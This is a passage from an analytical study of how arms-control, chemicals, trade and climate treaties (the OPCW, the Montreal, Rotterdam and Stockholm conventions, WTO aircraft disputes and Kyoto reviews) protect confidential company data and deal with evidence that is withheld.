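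Chemical companies strongly supported facility agreements during the negotiations. Sweden proposed dropping them because of their cost, and noted that without them the Secretariat would not need to store detailed descriptions of plants. The final system kept them for Schedule 2 plants but not for Schedule 3 plants. A Schedule 3 inspection lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors see records only if they and the inspected state agree that it would help.

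### What a state may not keep from the others

Each state designates its own information without giving reasons, but two rules prevent it from marking everything Highly Protected and telling the other parties nothing.

Certain data go routinely to all parties to the convention, however the data are classified. The Confidentiality Annex lists the initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and any other information that the treaty requires the OPCW to supply to everyone. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, every party has an unquestionable need to know these things, because it must be able to satisfy itself that the others are complying. A high classification affects only how a government receives the data. According to OPCW (2008), which gave guidance to national officials, an accredited representative had to make an appointment and collect confidential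 verification papers in person, from a particular room and in front of two members of staff.

This allows governments to check one another without the inspectors' help. States report national totals for their production, imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. If one country declares exporting 12 tonnes of a chemical to a neighbour that declares importing five, officials in other countries can see the mismatch and ask about it.

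The second rule is that a state may not use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance. Designating information as confidential does not reduce the duty to demonstrate compliance, so a state that refuses one means of doing so must offer another. Nor may a state withhold consent to the release of information in order to escape its obligations. The rule carries no automatic penalty, and the policy does not tell inspectors to draw an adverse inference when a state refuses access, so the other parties have to interpret the refusal themselves. Such an instruction would be hard to write, because an honest firm protecting a valuable recipe and a dishonest one hiding a production line may both refuse.

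The other parties would receive general reports on the inspection programme and the invented plant's declaration. They would not routinely see the production records, the flow diagram or the inspectors' notes on the catalyst room, and the Secretariat may have to make the inspection report less sensitive before passing it on. A government that wants further confidential details for a particular purpose needs clearance from the Director-General or a delegate and the agreement of the state concerned.

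The other parties therefore have to trust that the inspectors asked the right questions and tested the right sample. They also have to trust the declarations for plants that qualify for inspection but that the OPCW does not inspect. Their strongest remedy is a challenge inspection. The requesting state may ask to send an observer, but the inspected state must agree to the observer's access, and the requesting state is responsible if the observer discloses anything confidential.

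This gives the parties more than they would get if a firm sent its file to a panel under seal, because inspectors see the plant working as well as the papers its owner chooses to show, and governments can compare the declared figures. The system suits questions with a narrow answer, such as whether a listed chemical is present. A panel that had to judge how dangerous a new product is could not rely on a yes or no from an instrument. The method does not transfer easily even to other weapons, and efforts to agree a similar protocol for biological weapons failed in 2001.

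### Breaches and the Confidentiality Commission

Under the policy, any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information is a breach, whether or not it was intentional or caused harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a separate violation, even if no information is disclosed. The Director-General must investigate when a state alleges a breach, or when there is enough evidence for a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules.

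If a preliminary review shows a case to answer that affects a state's interests, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council. A staff member under suspicion may lose access to information, be suspended or go unpaid during the investigation. The Director-General then writes two reports, a full one for those directly involved and one without the confidential details, which any party may request. If the investigation takes more than three months, everyone entitled to the full report except the people under investigation receives an account of the delay.

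The penalties depend on who was responsible. Serving staff face discipline, and former staff can lose financial benefits such as those from the OPCW's provident fund. International officials normally have immunity from prosecution for what they do at work, but the Director-General may waive it after a serious breach that has caused damage, so that a national court can hear the case. If a government appears to have leaked the information, the Director-General may take the matter to the Executive Council.

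The treaty also provides for a Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, serve in a personal capacity. Governments nominate them for their experience in fields such as the chemical industry, data security or international law, and they may hold no other office in the OPCW. The Commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach, disputes between two states that choose to bring them, and other confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it. A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask for the Commission to meet.

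The Commission first tries mediation, if necessary through a committee with one member from each region. If that fails, it reports on the facts to the disputing parties and recommends further steps, but its recommendations are not binding. It can make a binding decision only when the dispute is between two states and both agree to this. A state with a grievance against the OPCW itself can therefore get mediation and a report, but the Commission cannot order a remedy.

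The drafters never agreed on who should pay for damage caused by breaches of confidentiality. In 1995 the expert group noted that no further proposal on compensation had come forward and left the question for later study. The current policy still prescribes no compensation and leaves the matter to national law or separate agreements. The annex excludes the OPCW's liability for breaches by its staff. Thorough record-keeping may discourage leaks and help to identify who was responsible, but it does not compensate a company for a lost secret. Leaks and intrusions have occurred since.

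### Why a firm depends on its government

Nearly all these confidentiality rights belong to states. A state designates the information, chooses its level, negotiates access and receives the inspectors' copies. Only an official representative of a state may hand its information to the OPCW. When Greco examined the draft annex in 1991, he noticed that it did not mention the companies that would own the inspected plants. He proposed requiring states to take the companies' suggestions into account where necessary.

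The owner of the secret catalyst would have to ask its government to mark the production records Highly Protected, and then rely on the escort officers to defend the locked room. The owner and the escorts usually want the same thing, and the Indian manual lists protecting the facility's confidential information as one of the escorts' main functions. But officials may want to end an awkward inspection quickly, or to keep an unresolved ambiguity off their country's record, and could concede more than the owner would.

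If the recipe leaked, the firm could not complain directly to the Director-General. Its government would have to allege the breach, nominate the firm's representatives if the investigators wanted to consult them, and decide whether to pursue the matter in the Confidentiality Commission, where a company has no standing. A government might stay silent if it had other business with the state responsible.

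The firm could turn to national courts, but its chances would depend on where the leak happened and who caused it. Tanzman and Kellman report that in many countries a private person who discloses business secrets is liable for damages, and that officials can face fines or prison. South African regulations allow up to ten years' imprisonment for a breach of confidentiality, and British law up to two. Foreign companies usually receive the same protection as local ones, which is little help where that protection is weak. The main intellectual property treaties that Tanzman and Kellman reviewed had no specific procedures for settling such disputes. If the person responsible worked for the OPCW, the firm would also need the Director-General to waive that person's immunity before it could bring a case.

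Companies are in a weaker position under the Convention than Monsanto was in 1984. Monsanto could sue the United States government over its pesticide data because the same authority had demanded the studies, promised to protect them and was answerable in an American court. A company covered by the Convention gives its secrets to one government, which passes them to an international organisation whose staff have immunity. National law can provide some of the missing protection. Tanzman and Kellman suggest that if a firm and its government disagree about whether information is confidential, officials should postpone disclosure until the firm has had a chance to object, and that the firm might then appeal to a court. They add that such protections should not hinder the state's duty to send the OPCW what the treaty requires.

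## Confidential information in the chemicals conventions, 1987 to 2013

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also leaves companies' confidential information with their governments. Each government reports how much of each controlled chemical its country produced, imported and exported in a year, and there are no treaty inspections of chemical plants. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

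If a country has only one manufacturer, the national production figure is that company's output, and a rival could use it to estimate the company's market share. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took up the problem at their first meeting, held in Helsinki in May 1989 according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989).

### Secret ozone data

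The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/11* lets each government decide which of its figures are confidential and requires the Secretariat to guarantee professional secrecy. In its reports, the Secretariat combines figures from several parties so that readers cannot identify a confidential one. It also publishes a world total for each chemical.

Combining figures protects a company only if enough countries contribute to the sum. Suppose three countries make 200, 60 and 40 tonnes of a chemical, and only the first lets the Secretariat publish its figure. Any reader can subtract that figure from the world total of 300 and learn that the other two made 100 tonnes between them. The government of the country that made 60 can then subtract its own figure and learn that the third made 40.

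Any party may apply in writing to see another party's confidential data if it promises to keep them secret, although the decision sets no penalty for breaking that promise. A government can therefore check another's figures without having an expert on any panel. The Secretariat must also make data available in confidence when the parties need them to settle a dispute.

A blank cell in a reporting form can also be ambiguous, because it might mean zero, unknown or withheld. The parties have adopted several decisions on reporting zeros. For 2024, eight parties submitted forms with blank cells, and all eight later either confirmed that the blanks meant zero or sent different forms, according to a 2026 report by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

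Scientists can check some of the reports by measuring gases in the air, but this works better for the whole world than for a single country. According to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat document, all the available regional estimates from observations of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making a refrigerant, added up to only 43 ± 10 per cent of global emissions in 2023. Scientists can therefore have evidence that the reports are too low without knowing who under-reported. The Protocol's technical panel based its 2025 report on HFC-23 on what parties had reported to the Secretariat and to the fund that helps developing countries comply.

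### Requests to keep using methyl bromide

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel handles more sensitive material when a government asks for an exemption. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored goods, by January 2005, and developing countries by January 2015, except for uses that the parties agree are critical. A government asking for this exemption must determine that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative.

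Assessing feasibility requires figures that growers prefer to keep private. UNEP's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005) lists measures that include the prices of methyl bromide and its alternatives, revenue with and without the gas, and the change in profit margin.

A grower or trade body applies to its own government, which may nominate the use by 24 January. A specialist committee under the panel reads the nomination, sends questions by 7 March and expects answers by 28 March. The panel reviews the committee's recommendations and reports to all parties in May, and the parties decide at their annual meeting.

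A grower's figures are first subject to national rules. In the United States, EPA (2015) told methyl bromide applicants to send confidential material under separate cover and mark it as confidential business information. In its call for applications under the similar scheme for essential uses of other ozone-depleting chemicals, the agency also warned that it would present data in aggregate (EPA, 2005).

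The handbook describes confidential information as rare in nominations and gives it the same protection as confidential ozone data. It also urges governments to combine similar nominations so that nobody can trace a figure to one producer.

Merging can hide weak requests, a problem the handbook does not discuss. Suppose five plant nurseries each want ten tonnes of methyl bromide. Switching to an alternative would cut revenue by 2% at two of them and by 30% at the other three. A merged nomination might show an average loss of 18.8% on 50 tonnes, which looks like a reasonable case for the full amount. Separate figures would show that 20 of those tonnes are hard to justify.

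The people who read the nominations are often close to the industry, because few others know the alternatives well. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* deals with this mainly through disclosure and exclusion. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. They declare relevant jobs, shares and patents every year, and may not knowingly benefit from non-public information they obtain through the work. Observers may not attend meetings, and only members and people designated by the panel or its committees may see drafts and other materials.

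A member may decline to declare an interest if doing so would compromise the confidentiality of commercial information. The member must then say that they are declining and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. For example, a chemist under contract to develop a secret substitute for methyl bromide could keep the contract confidential, but could not judge requests that the substitute might affect.

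The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, which contains the methyl bromide committee's working procedures, requires the committee to explain its reasoning. If the committee recommends a cut, it must cite evidence and indicate where alternatives work in similar circumstances, which it cannot fully do if the decisive evidence is secret.

The procedures reduce the problem by placing the burden of proof on the government that wants the exemption. If it supplies too little information, the committee must classify the request as "unable to assess" and state what was missing. The government then has until early August to supply it. The committee draws no adverse inference if the government withholds the figures, but the government risks not getting its exemption.

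That incentive works because the party holding the information is also asking for something. A manufacturer whose chemical faces a global ban may instead benefit from delay.

### The Rotterdam Convention's list

The Rotterdam Convention (1998) covers hazardous chemicals that governments have already banned or severely restricted. A government must notify the Secretariat within 90 days of taking such action. Once the Secretariat has acceptable notifications about a chemical from at least two regions of the world, an expert committee reviews them and recommends whether to list the chemical. Importing countries decide in advance whether to accept shipments of listed chemicals. The committee therefore usually sees a regulator's account of a company's evidence rather than the evidence itself.

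Article 14 obliges parties that exchange information to protect anything confidential "as mutually agreed". It then lists what they may not regard as confidential for the purposes of the Convention:

- the information that the treaty requires in a notification of a ban, or in a developing country's proposal to list a dangerous pesticide formulation, including the chemical's name, uses and toxic properties;
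- the safety data sheet that accompanies a chemical for use at work;
- the chemical's expiry date;
- precautionary measures, including hazard classification, the nature of the risk and safety advice;
- the summary results of toxicity tests, both on health and on the environment.

The treaty's rule against secrecy is weaker for the production date, which parties shall only "generally" not treat as confidential. *International Tools for Preventing Local Pesticide Problems*, a guide to the chemicals conventions, lists the production date alongside the expiry date without that qualification.

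The list leaves out much of what a company values, including the manufacturing process and the full test reports. An importing country is entitled to treat the summary results of a rat study as open, but the list does not give it the same right to the measurements on each animal, which it would need to check the laboratory's interpretation.

### Health and safety information under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions

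The Stockholm Convention of 2001 has a broader rule. Under Article 9(5), information on the health and safety of humans and the environment is not confidential, and parties protect other information as mutually agreed. The Minamata Convention, the 2013 treaty on mercury, has the same rule in Article 17.

The Rotterdam list names documents and types of data, while the later treaties name a subject. A civil servant can apply the list in a few minutes, because it is easy to tell whether a paper is a safety data sheet. But the list does not cover evidence that its drafters left out, such as measurements of a chemical in breast milk that no notification includes. The later treaties' rule would cover those measurements, and arguably the full rat study too.

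The drawback of the broad rule is that its scope is uncertain. A factory's yearly output is commercial information, but it also helps to determine how much of a toxic chemical reaches a nearby river, so a neighbour might call it health information. A company and a campaign group will predictably classify such information differently, and neither treaty's rule appoints anyone to settle the disagreement.

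According to *International Tools for Preventing Local Pesticide Problems*, the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions make clear that nobody should withhold health and safety information from the public on grounds of confidentiality. The wording does rule out that justification, but it does not require a company to hand over a study it has never submitted.

### The Stockholm committee's code

The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee receives information from companies and governments on every chemical it considers, so it needed more definite rules than Article 9(5) provided. In 2005 it adopted provisional arrangements. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties, these allowed a party or observer to label specific items as confidential, and the Secretariat or the committee would then discuss with the submitter whether the label was necessary.

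In 2006 the committee sent a fuller draft code to the Conference of the Parties to the Stockholm Convention, according to the committee's decision. The Conference adopted it the following year in a decision that calls it simply the code of practice.

The code is in force as an adopted text, although the booklet that the Secretariat printed in April 2008 still had the word "draft" on its cover. The booklet describes its contents as what the Conference decided in 2007, and the printers most likely reused the title of the 2006 annex. The Stockholm Convention's *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2010), the edition of November 2010, dropped the word, and the list of guidance on the Convention's website also omits it.

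The code begins by requiring anyone who submits information to try to make it non-confidential. It also turns the broad rule of Article 9(5) into a list, using the headings of two treaty annexes. Annex E sets out what goes into a risk profile, the committee's assessment of the danger. Annex F sets out the social and economic information the committee considers when it weighs possible controls.

| Stage | What nobody may mark as confidential | What a submitter may ask to mark |
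|---|---|---|
| Risk profile (Annex E) | Releases; hazards; behaviour in the environment; monitoring data; exposure; existing risk assessments, labels and hazard classes; status under other treaties | Quantities produced and where; uses |
| Possible controls (Annex F) | Risks of alternatives; effects of controls on health, farming and wildlife; public information and education; capacity to monitor and control; controls already in place | Cost and feasibility of controls; cost, feasibility, effectiveness and availability of alternatives; economic and social costs; waste and disposal |

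The left-hand column covers nearly all the evidence on whether a chemical is dangerous. Exemptions depend on whether the world can do without the chemical, and the right-hand column covers much of the evidence on that question.

Information also cannot be marked confidential if it is already public, or if the law of its country of origin does not allow it to be kept confidential. The second exclusion can treat competitors unequally. If one country requires manufacturers to publish their output and its neighbour does not, the committee must treat output figures from the first country as public but may keep those from the second confidential.

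Data that must be disclosed can also reveal data that may be kept confidential. For example, if a plant must disclose that it released two tonnes of a chemical last year, and engineers know that plants of that type lose about 0.5% of what they make, anyone can estimate that it made 400 tonnes.

It is unclear whether the list is complete. The code repeats the general rule on health and safety information in one paragraph, gives the list in the next, and bars marking information under either as confidential. A campaigner could argue that the general rule must therefore add something to the list, so that production figures lose protection when production affects people's exposure. A narrower reading is probably better, because the drafters made releases open but left out production and uses, the two headings just before releases. That would be odd if they thought Article 9(5) already opened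 both.

### Marking information and withdrawing it

In an invented case, the committee is reviewing a flame retardant, and a manufacturers' association attending as an observer wants an exemption for aircraft wiring. Its evidence is that two customers buy 300 tonnes a year for this purpose and that trials of three substitutes failed.

The association can submit this evidence and mark it as confidential without going through a government, because the Stockholm code gives observers the same right as parties. Unlike a state under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it must provide documents explaining why the information is confidential.

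The Secretariat or the committee's chair then discusses the label with the association. Under the 2005 arrangements, the whole committee could take part in that discussion. The two sides must agree that the code applies and on how the members will get access. As far as practicable, the association must also supply a public version. This version might show that three substitutes failed a fire test but leave out the customers and the tonnage.

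If they cannot agree, the association may withdraw the information. This makes it safer for a company to approach the committee, because asking for protection does not commit it to disclosure. The rule also favours the submitter in any bargaining over the label, because the Secretariat cannot keep the file and declare it open, and the code contains no instruction for the committee to draw an adverse inference from the withdrawal.

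The committee can still refuse to recommend the exemption for lack of evidence, much as the methyl bromide committee does, which gives the association a reason to accept a narrower label. But if the file held figures that weakened the association's case, such as results from a successful trial of a fourth substitute, the association would lose nothing by withdrawing it, and the committee members might never learn that the file existed.

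### Reading under supervision

Once the two sides agree on a label, the association sends the marked pages on paper, separately from everything else, with the label on each page. The Secretariat confirms receipt and promises in writing to protect the material. It may not store the material in an electronic database without the association's consent. It keeps the file in a locked place and logs each time someone takes it out. Staff may see it only if they need to, and must first sign a non-disclosure declaration.

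Committee members must sign a similar declaration. They can then read the file together in a closed session or alone at the Secretariat's offices, under supervision. Between meetings, a member can get a copy by post only if the association agrees. Members may also choose not to receive confidential information, which might appeal to someone who works for a regulator and does not want to face questions about a company's secrets later.

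The committee must close any session in which it has to use the confidential material. It may invite the submitter to take part, so the association's engineers could explain why the trials failed. This lets members question the people who ran the tests, but it also gives one side a private hearing. A company that sells one of the rejected substitutes might learn from the open version that its product had failed, but it could not attend to argue that the test was unfair. The code does not require the committee to hear that company separately.

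The committee's decisions, recommendations and reports may not contain confidential information. When the listing procedure ends, the Secretariat returns the file to the association, or destroys it if the association prefers, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

The code has no procedure like the OPCW's for handling leaks. The committee relies on signed declarations and whatever national law or United Nations staff rules provide. The declarations do not change members' duties under national law. If a member's country requires officials to disclose documents on request, the association cannot be sure whether that duty or the duty of confidentiality would prevail.

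### Who cannot read the file

The committee has 31 seats and the Convention has more than 180 parties, so most governments have no national who has read the aircraft evidence. The code grants access to members, authorised staff and the submitter, and forbids disclosure to anyone else, including the officials who nominated a member. A government with a national on the committee therefore has no formal right to the evidence, but in practice it is better off than the others because it can ask an expert it trusts whether the exemption seems justified, even if the expert cannot explain why.

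This is stricter than the Montreal Protocol, which lets any party read another's confidential data after promising to protect them. It is also awkward because all the parties to the treaty decide together what to ban. A delegate from an island state who doubts that aircraft need the chemical would have only the committee's recommendation and the association's public version. The delegate's government could demand more reasons before agreeing, but the committee could not publish the figures needed to answer it.

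The code also forbids sending confidential information to experts who are not members, even if no one on the committee knows how insulation behaves in an aircraft wing. The methyl bromide committee has more freedom, since it may bring in consulting experts and the ozone panel may designate other people to see its materials.

The ban does the committee more harm than it prevents, because members have to take the association's account of the failed trials largely on trust. It has some justification, since specialists in a narrow field often work for the companies that compete in it, and each additional reader makes a leak harder to trace. But a specialist whom the association had accepted, and who had signed the same declaration as the members, would add little risk. The code already relies on members' signatures, and the OPCW lets outside laboratories analyse samples under secrecy agreements.

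The third group consists of later committee members. Members serve fixed terms, and exemptions often come up for review after the people who recommended them have left. By then the Secretariat may have returned the file. Without it, the new members could ask the association for fresh evidence, but they could not check whether use had really fallen from 300 tonnes or whether the association had changed its account of the trials.

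The code gives them two possible remedies. The public version survives, and the Secretariat can ask the association for permission to keep the original. Both require planning ahead, and the association has little reason to help a future committee find inconsistencies. Requiring the Secretariat to keep a sealed copy for as long as the exemption lasts would solve most of the problem.

It is also doubtful whether the code covers such reviews. It applies to information submitted under Article 8 of the Convention, which governs the listing of new chemicals, and reviewing an exemption for a chemical already on the list is a different procedure. On a literal reading, the code would not protect the association's second submission, and the Secretariat would have to negotiate new terms with the association or apply the code by analogy.

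### Missing data at the 2025 meeting

Exemption reviews now take up more of the committee's time. At its meeting in Rome in September and October 2025, it agreed terms for reviewing exemptions for PFOS, a persistent chemical, and left similar work on a group of chlorinated paraffins for 2026, according to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations. Thirty members and 109 observers attended.

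Missing evidence also delayed a listing at the meeting. The committee could not agree on the only draft risk profile before it, which covered a group of dioxins and furans that contain bromine. The members postponed the decision to collect more information on the link between the chemicals' long-distance travel and harm to human health. As a result, the next Conference of the Parties will have no new chemicals to consider for the first time since 2009.

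Commercial secrecy probably did not cause that delay. These dioxins and furans are mostly unwanted by-products, and the missing information concerned exposure and harm, which nobody may mark as confidential. Stronger powers to demand company files would probably have helped little, because the committee needed more research.

The committee's work on products and waste is more likely to involve confidential information. At the same meeting, it decided to improve its collection of Annex F data on persistent chemicals in stockpiles, goods in use and waste. The companies that made or bought the goods hold much of this data, and under the code they may ask to keep evidence on uses, alternatives and disposal confidential.

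## What trade and climate reviewers do when information is withheld, 1999 onwards

An observer that withdraws its evidence from the Stockholm committee may not get what it wants, but the code sets no further consequence. In a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute, by contrast, adjudicators may infer from a government's refusal to provide evidence that the evidence would have hurt its case. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, reviewers could replace a country's doubtful emissions figure with a deliberately unfavourable one.

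### Canada's aircraft loans

When one government accuses another of breaking WTO rules, a panel of usually three people hears the case. A standing Appellate Body reviewed the panels' legal conclusions until December 2019, when it was left with too few members to hear new appeals. WTO panels judge disputes rather than assess products, but they also depend on company information that reaches them through governments.

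In the late 1990s Brazil and Canada, home to the regional jet makers Embraer and Bombardier, accused each other of subsidising aircraft exports. Canada's state export lender, the Export Development Corporation, had financed sales of Bombardier jets. Such a loan is a subsidy if the borrower pays less than the market rate, so the case depended on the loan terms. The panel asked Canada for the terms of one sale to an American airline. Canada refused, arguing that the panel's procedures did not protect business information well enough. Brazil asked the panel to infer that the loan was subsidised. The panel declined, and Brazil appealed.

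In August 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* that governments have a duty to respond fully when a panel asks for information, although the WTO's dispute rules use the word "should". It also held that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal. Such an inference is an ordinary conclusion from the facts, including the refusal itself, and not a punishment.

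The Appellate Body also left the decision to the panel's discretion. It indicated that it might well have drawn the inference itself, but found no legal error in the panel's choice not to. According to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government account of the ruling, the Appellate Body upheld the finding that Brazil had not made an initial case that the loans conferred a benefit, so Canada won the point despite having broken a duty to answer.

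There is a reasonable argument for this outcome. An inference fills a gap in a case, and a complainant with no other evidence could otherwise win by requesting files it expects the other side to withhold. But the rule favours the government that holds the documents. Brazil could not easily prove that a loan was cheap without seeing the interest rate.

According to the WTO, Brazil and Canada sent a joint letter on 27 May 1999 asking the Appellate Body to apply the panel's procedures for protecting business information to the appeal. The Appellate Body held a hearing on 10 June and refused the next day because it considered the existing confidentiality duties of its members, its staff and the governments adequate.

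### Two tiers of secrets in the Airbus and Boeing cases

The United States and the European Union began a much larger pair of disputes in 2004, over government support for Airbus and Boeing. European governments had lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft, and Airbus repaid much of it through a levy on each aircraft it sold. To decide whether the loans were cheaper than bank loans, the panel needed the loan terms and Airbus's sales forecasts. The opposing party, the United States, was home to Boeing, Airbus's only large competitor.

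The panels and later the Appellate Body adopted special procedures for two tiers of information, business confidential information and highly sensitive business information. The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States*, a later panel's report on whether Europe had complied, lists a set of procedures for both tiers among its annexes.

| Tier | Typical content | How the opposing side could read it | What the public received |
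|---|---|---|---|
| Business confidential information | Unpublished costs or loan terms | Approved officials and advisers worked from protected copies | Reports and submissions with the details removed |
| Highly sensitive business information | Prices offered to particular airlines, or sales forecasts | A shorter list of approved readers used secure rooms and computers with no outside connection | Nothing beyond general conclusions |

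Each government named the people it wanted to have access, and the lists left out employees of the rival manufacturer. A lawyer advising Washington could therefore study Airbus's figures but could not show them to Boeing's sales staff. People who read upper-tier information could not take copies away, but they could still remember the prices they had seen.

The procedures let the opposing party's representatives read the evidence and argue about it. An American official whose case depends on showing that a sales forecast was too optimistic will check each assumption, with help from advisers who know the industry, whereas a neutral expert may accept the forecast if it looks plausible. In the Stockholm committee's closed sessions, by contrast, the submitter's engineers may attend, but a company selling the rejected alternative has no right to.

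The public versions of the Appellate Body's reports on Airbus, WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018), and Boeing, WTO's *United States* (2019), omit confidential business details. The public version of USTR's *Other Appellant Submission of the United States of America* (2016) omits the information in both tiers. Outsiders can still follow the legal reasoning in these documents, but often can't find the number they would need to recalculate a loan's rate of return. The compliance panel in the Airbus case also had a procedure for opening part of its meeting with the parties to the public.

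This arrangement suited two rich governments with opposite interests. Each held secrets belonging to the other's manufacturer, so both had a reason to prevent leaks, and both could pay specialists to read the files. Governments that joined the cases as third parties, including Australia and Brazil, had less access. A treaty with more than 180 parties could not give every government the same access without multiplying the number of people who might leak a secret.

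Better protection, such as secure reading rooms, also makes an adverse inference more reliable, because it removes an honest reason for refusing to disclose. Suppose a panel thinks there is an even chance that a loan was subsidised. If 90% of governments with subsidised loans would refuse to show them, and 30% of those with ordinary loans would too, a refusal raises the probability of a subsidy to 75%. If weak protection increases that 30% to 80%, the probability rises only to 53%.

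### The code for greenhouse gas inventories

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), developed countries report their emissions every year in a national inventory. Teams of foreign experts review the inventory, with no opposing litigant involved. For a chemical plant, an inventory estimate is typically the quantity produced multiplied by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per tonne of product. As with ozone data, publishing either number can reveal confidential information about a company that runs its country's only plant.

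According to UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003), only 13 countries claimed confidentiality or merged figures to prevent disclosure between 2000 and 2002. These cases were concentrated in a few industries, including the chemical industry (six countries) and metal production (six). The convention's secretariat thought that the amount of confidential data might rise once procedures existed to protect it, but expected it to remain small compared with the rest of the data.

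The UNFCCC parties adopted a code of practice for confidential information on 12 December 2003, according to UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003). They extended it to Kyoto reviews in 2005. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government designates which information is confidential. It must also document its reasons, including any relevant laws. The code does not authorise the secretariat to reject the designation.

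The handling rules resemble the Stockholm committee's, including paper files in a locked cabinet and supervised reading. The UNFCCC secretariat's published internal procedures limit access to people who need the information, such as the lead reviewers and the expert on the industry concerned. An expert with a known conflict of interest over the data is barred from the entire review. Review reports must not contain the confidential information.

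A government can also keep the papers in its own country and let the team read them there under the government's rules. The reviewers have to settle their questions during the visit because they lose access when they leave. Experts who review from their own offices receive no confidential papers, since the secretariat cannot supervise them.

Kyoto's review guidelines bar experts who are nationals of the country under review, or whom that country has nominated or funded. This makes the reviewers independent of the country, but unlike an American lawyer reading Airbus's figures, they have no particular reason to look for errors that favour it.

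### How Kyoto reviewers replaced a missing figure

Under the Kyoto rules, countries had fixed emission allowances for 2008 to 2012 and could trade them, so a country could gain financially by underestimating its emissions. The decisions that UNFCCC published after the 2005 meeting therefore let reviewers replace a country's estimate with their own, a step called an "adjustment", when its data were incomplete or did not follow the agreed methods. A lack of transparency could also start this procedure.

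Before calculating an adjustment, reviewers had to give the country a chance to correct its inventory. They listed the problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and the country had six weeks to answer. If the answer was not good enough, they calculated an adjustment within eight weeks, and the country had four weeks to accept or reject it. Disputes went to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

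Reviewers started with the simplest available method, usually a standard emission factor combined with undisputed national data or with international statistics. They then multiplied the result by a "conservativeness factor" from a published table. For emissions between 2008 and 2012, the factors ranged from 1.02 for well-understood sources to 1.37 for the most uncertain ones.

Suppose a country's only nitric acid plant makes 200,000 tonnes a year and releases nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The government claims that a secret catalyst keeps emissions to 5 kilograms per tonne of acid but will not show the measurements. The reviewers accept the production figure and reject the emission factor. Suppose the standard factor for such plants is 7 kilograms. The published table sets a margin of 1.21 for this emission factor.

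| Estimate | Kilograms per tonne of acid | Tonnes of nitrous oxide a year |
|---|---|---|
| The government's claim | 5 | 1,000 |
| The standard factor | 7 | 1,400 |
| The standard factor × 1.21 | 8.47 | 1,694 |

The adjustment adds 694 tonnes of nitrous oxide. Kyoto counted each tonne as 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the country would need allowances for about 215,000 more tonnes. At an assumed price of €10 a tonne, secrecy would cost it about €2.2 million a year. If the government also withheld the production figure, the reviewers would have to rebuild the whole estimate and apply the larger margin of 1.37. If their production figure was also 200,000 tonnes, the estimate would be 1,918 tonnes of nitrous oxide.

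An adjustment could only count against the country. If the calculation produced a lower figure than the government had reported for one of those years, the reported figure stood. For the base year, from which negotiators had set the allowances, reviewers instead multiplied their figure by a factor below one, because a high figure would have given the country a larger allowance.

The penalty gives owners of clean plants a reason to open their records, but it does not deter the worst emitters, who may prefer the default. The drafters set the margins at the 75th percentile of the estimated uncertainty, so about a quarter of true values should exceed the adjusted one if the uncertainty estimates are right. If the plant really released 12 kilograms per tonne, its emissions would be 2,400 tonnes, and the country would save 706 tonnes' worth of allowances by accepting the reviewers' figure of 1,694.

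The rules were less clear about information that a country had designated as confidential. The guidelines told a government to submit such data, in accordance with its domestic law, once the team had promised to protect them. If the reviewers still had no access, they had to list in their report what they had requested but not seen. A later team that gained access could also recommend adjustments for the earlier years, which was normally prohibited. The parties required the final year's inventory to be reviewed either in the country or at a central meeting, both of which allowed supervised reading of confidential data.

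The texts are unclear on whether a team could adjust an estimate at once because a confidentiality claim had kept it from seeing the data. The provision on transparency suggests that it could, but the exception for earlier years suggests that the drafters expected many teams to note the gap and wait, especially when experts were working from their own offices. A country that never disclosed its data might therefore have faced only repeated notes about the gap. The penalty for late disclosure was also weaker than it looked, because only the current year's adjustment counted towards whether a country could keep trading allowances under the parties' rules. There is no well-known case of reviewers adjusting a figure because a government had kept it confidential, so there is little evidence that the threat of adjustment worked.

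Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that now governs most climate reporting, reviewers may recommend improvements but cannot make such adjustments to a country's numbers. UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) lets governments designate information as confidential and decide whether to show it to reviewers. It also replaces the old paper requirement with encrypted electronic systems, so even experts working remotely can receive confidential files. Access is easier than it was under Kyoto, but governments face weaker consequences for refusing it.

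### Who pays for the missing evidence

The rules in these treaties give the holder of a secret different reasons to share it.

| Setting | What follows if the evidence stays secret | Who bears the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm committee | The submitter may withdraw the evidence, and the committee decides without it | Depends on whether the submitter needs an exemption |
| Methyl bromide exemptions | The committee reports that it is unable to assess the request | The government asking |
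| WTO panel | The panel may draw an adverse inference | Either side, at the panel's discretion |
| Kyoto inventory review | Reviewers note the gap and may impose a conservative estimate | Mostly the country withholding |
| Paris Agreement review | Reviewers may recommend better reporting | Everyone relying on the figure |

Withholding information hurts a company seeking an exemption more than one opposing a ban, because the company seeking the exemption has to prove its case. Drafters can therefore change the incentive to withhold it by changing who has the burden of proof, without accusing anyone of hiding something.

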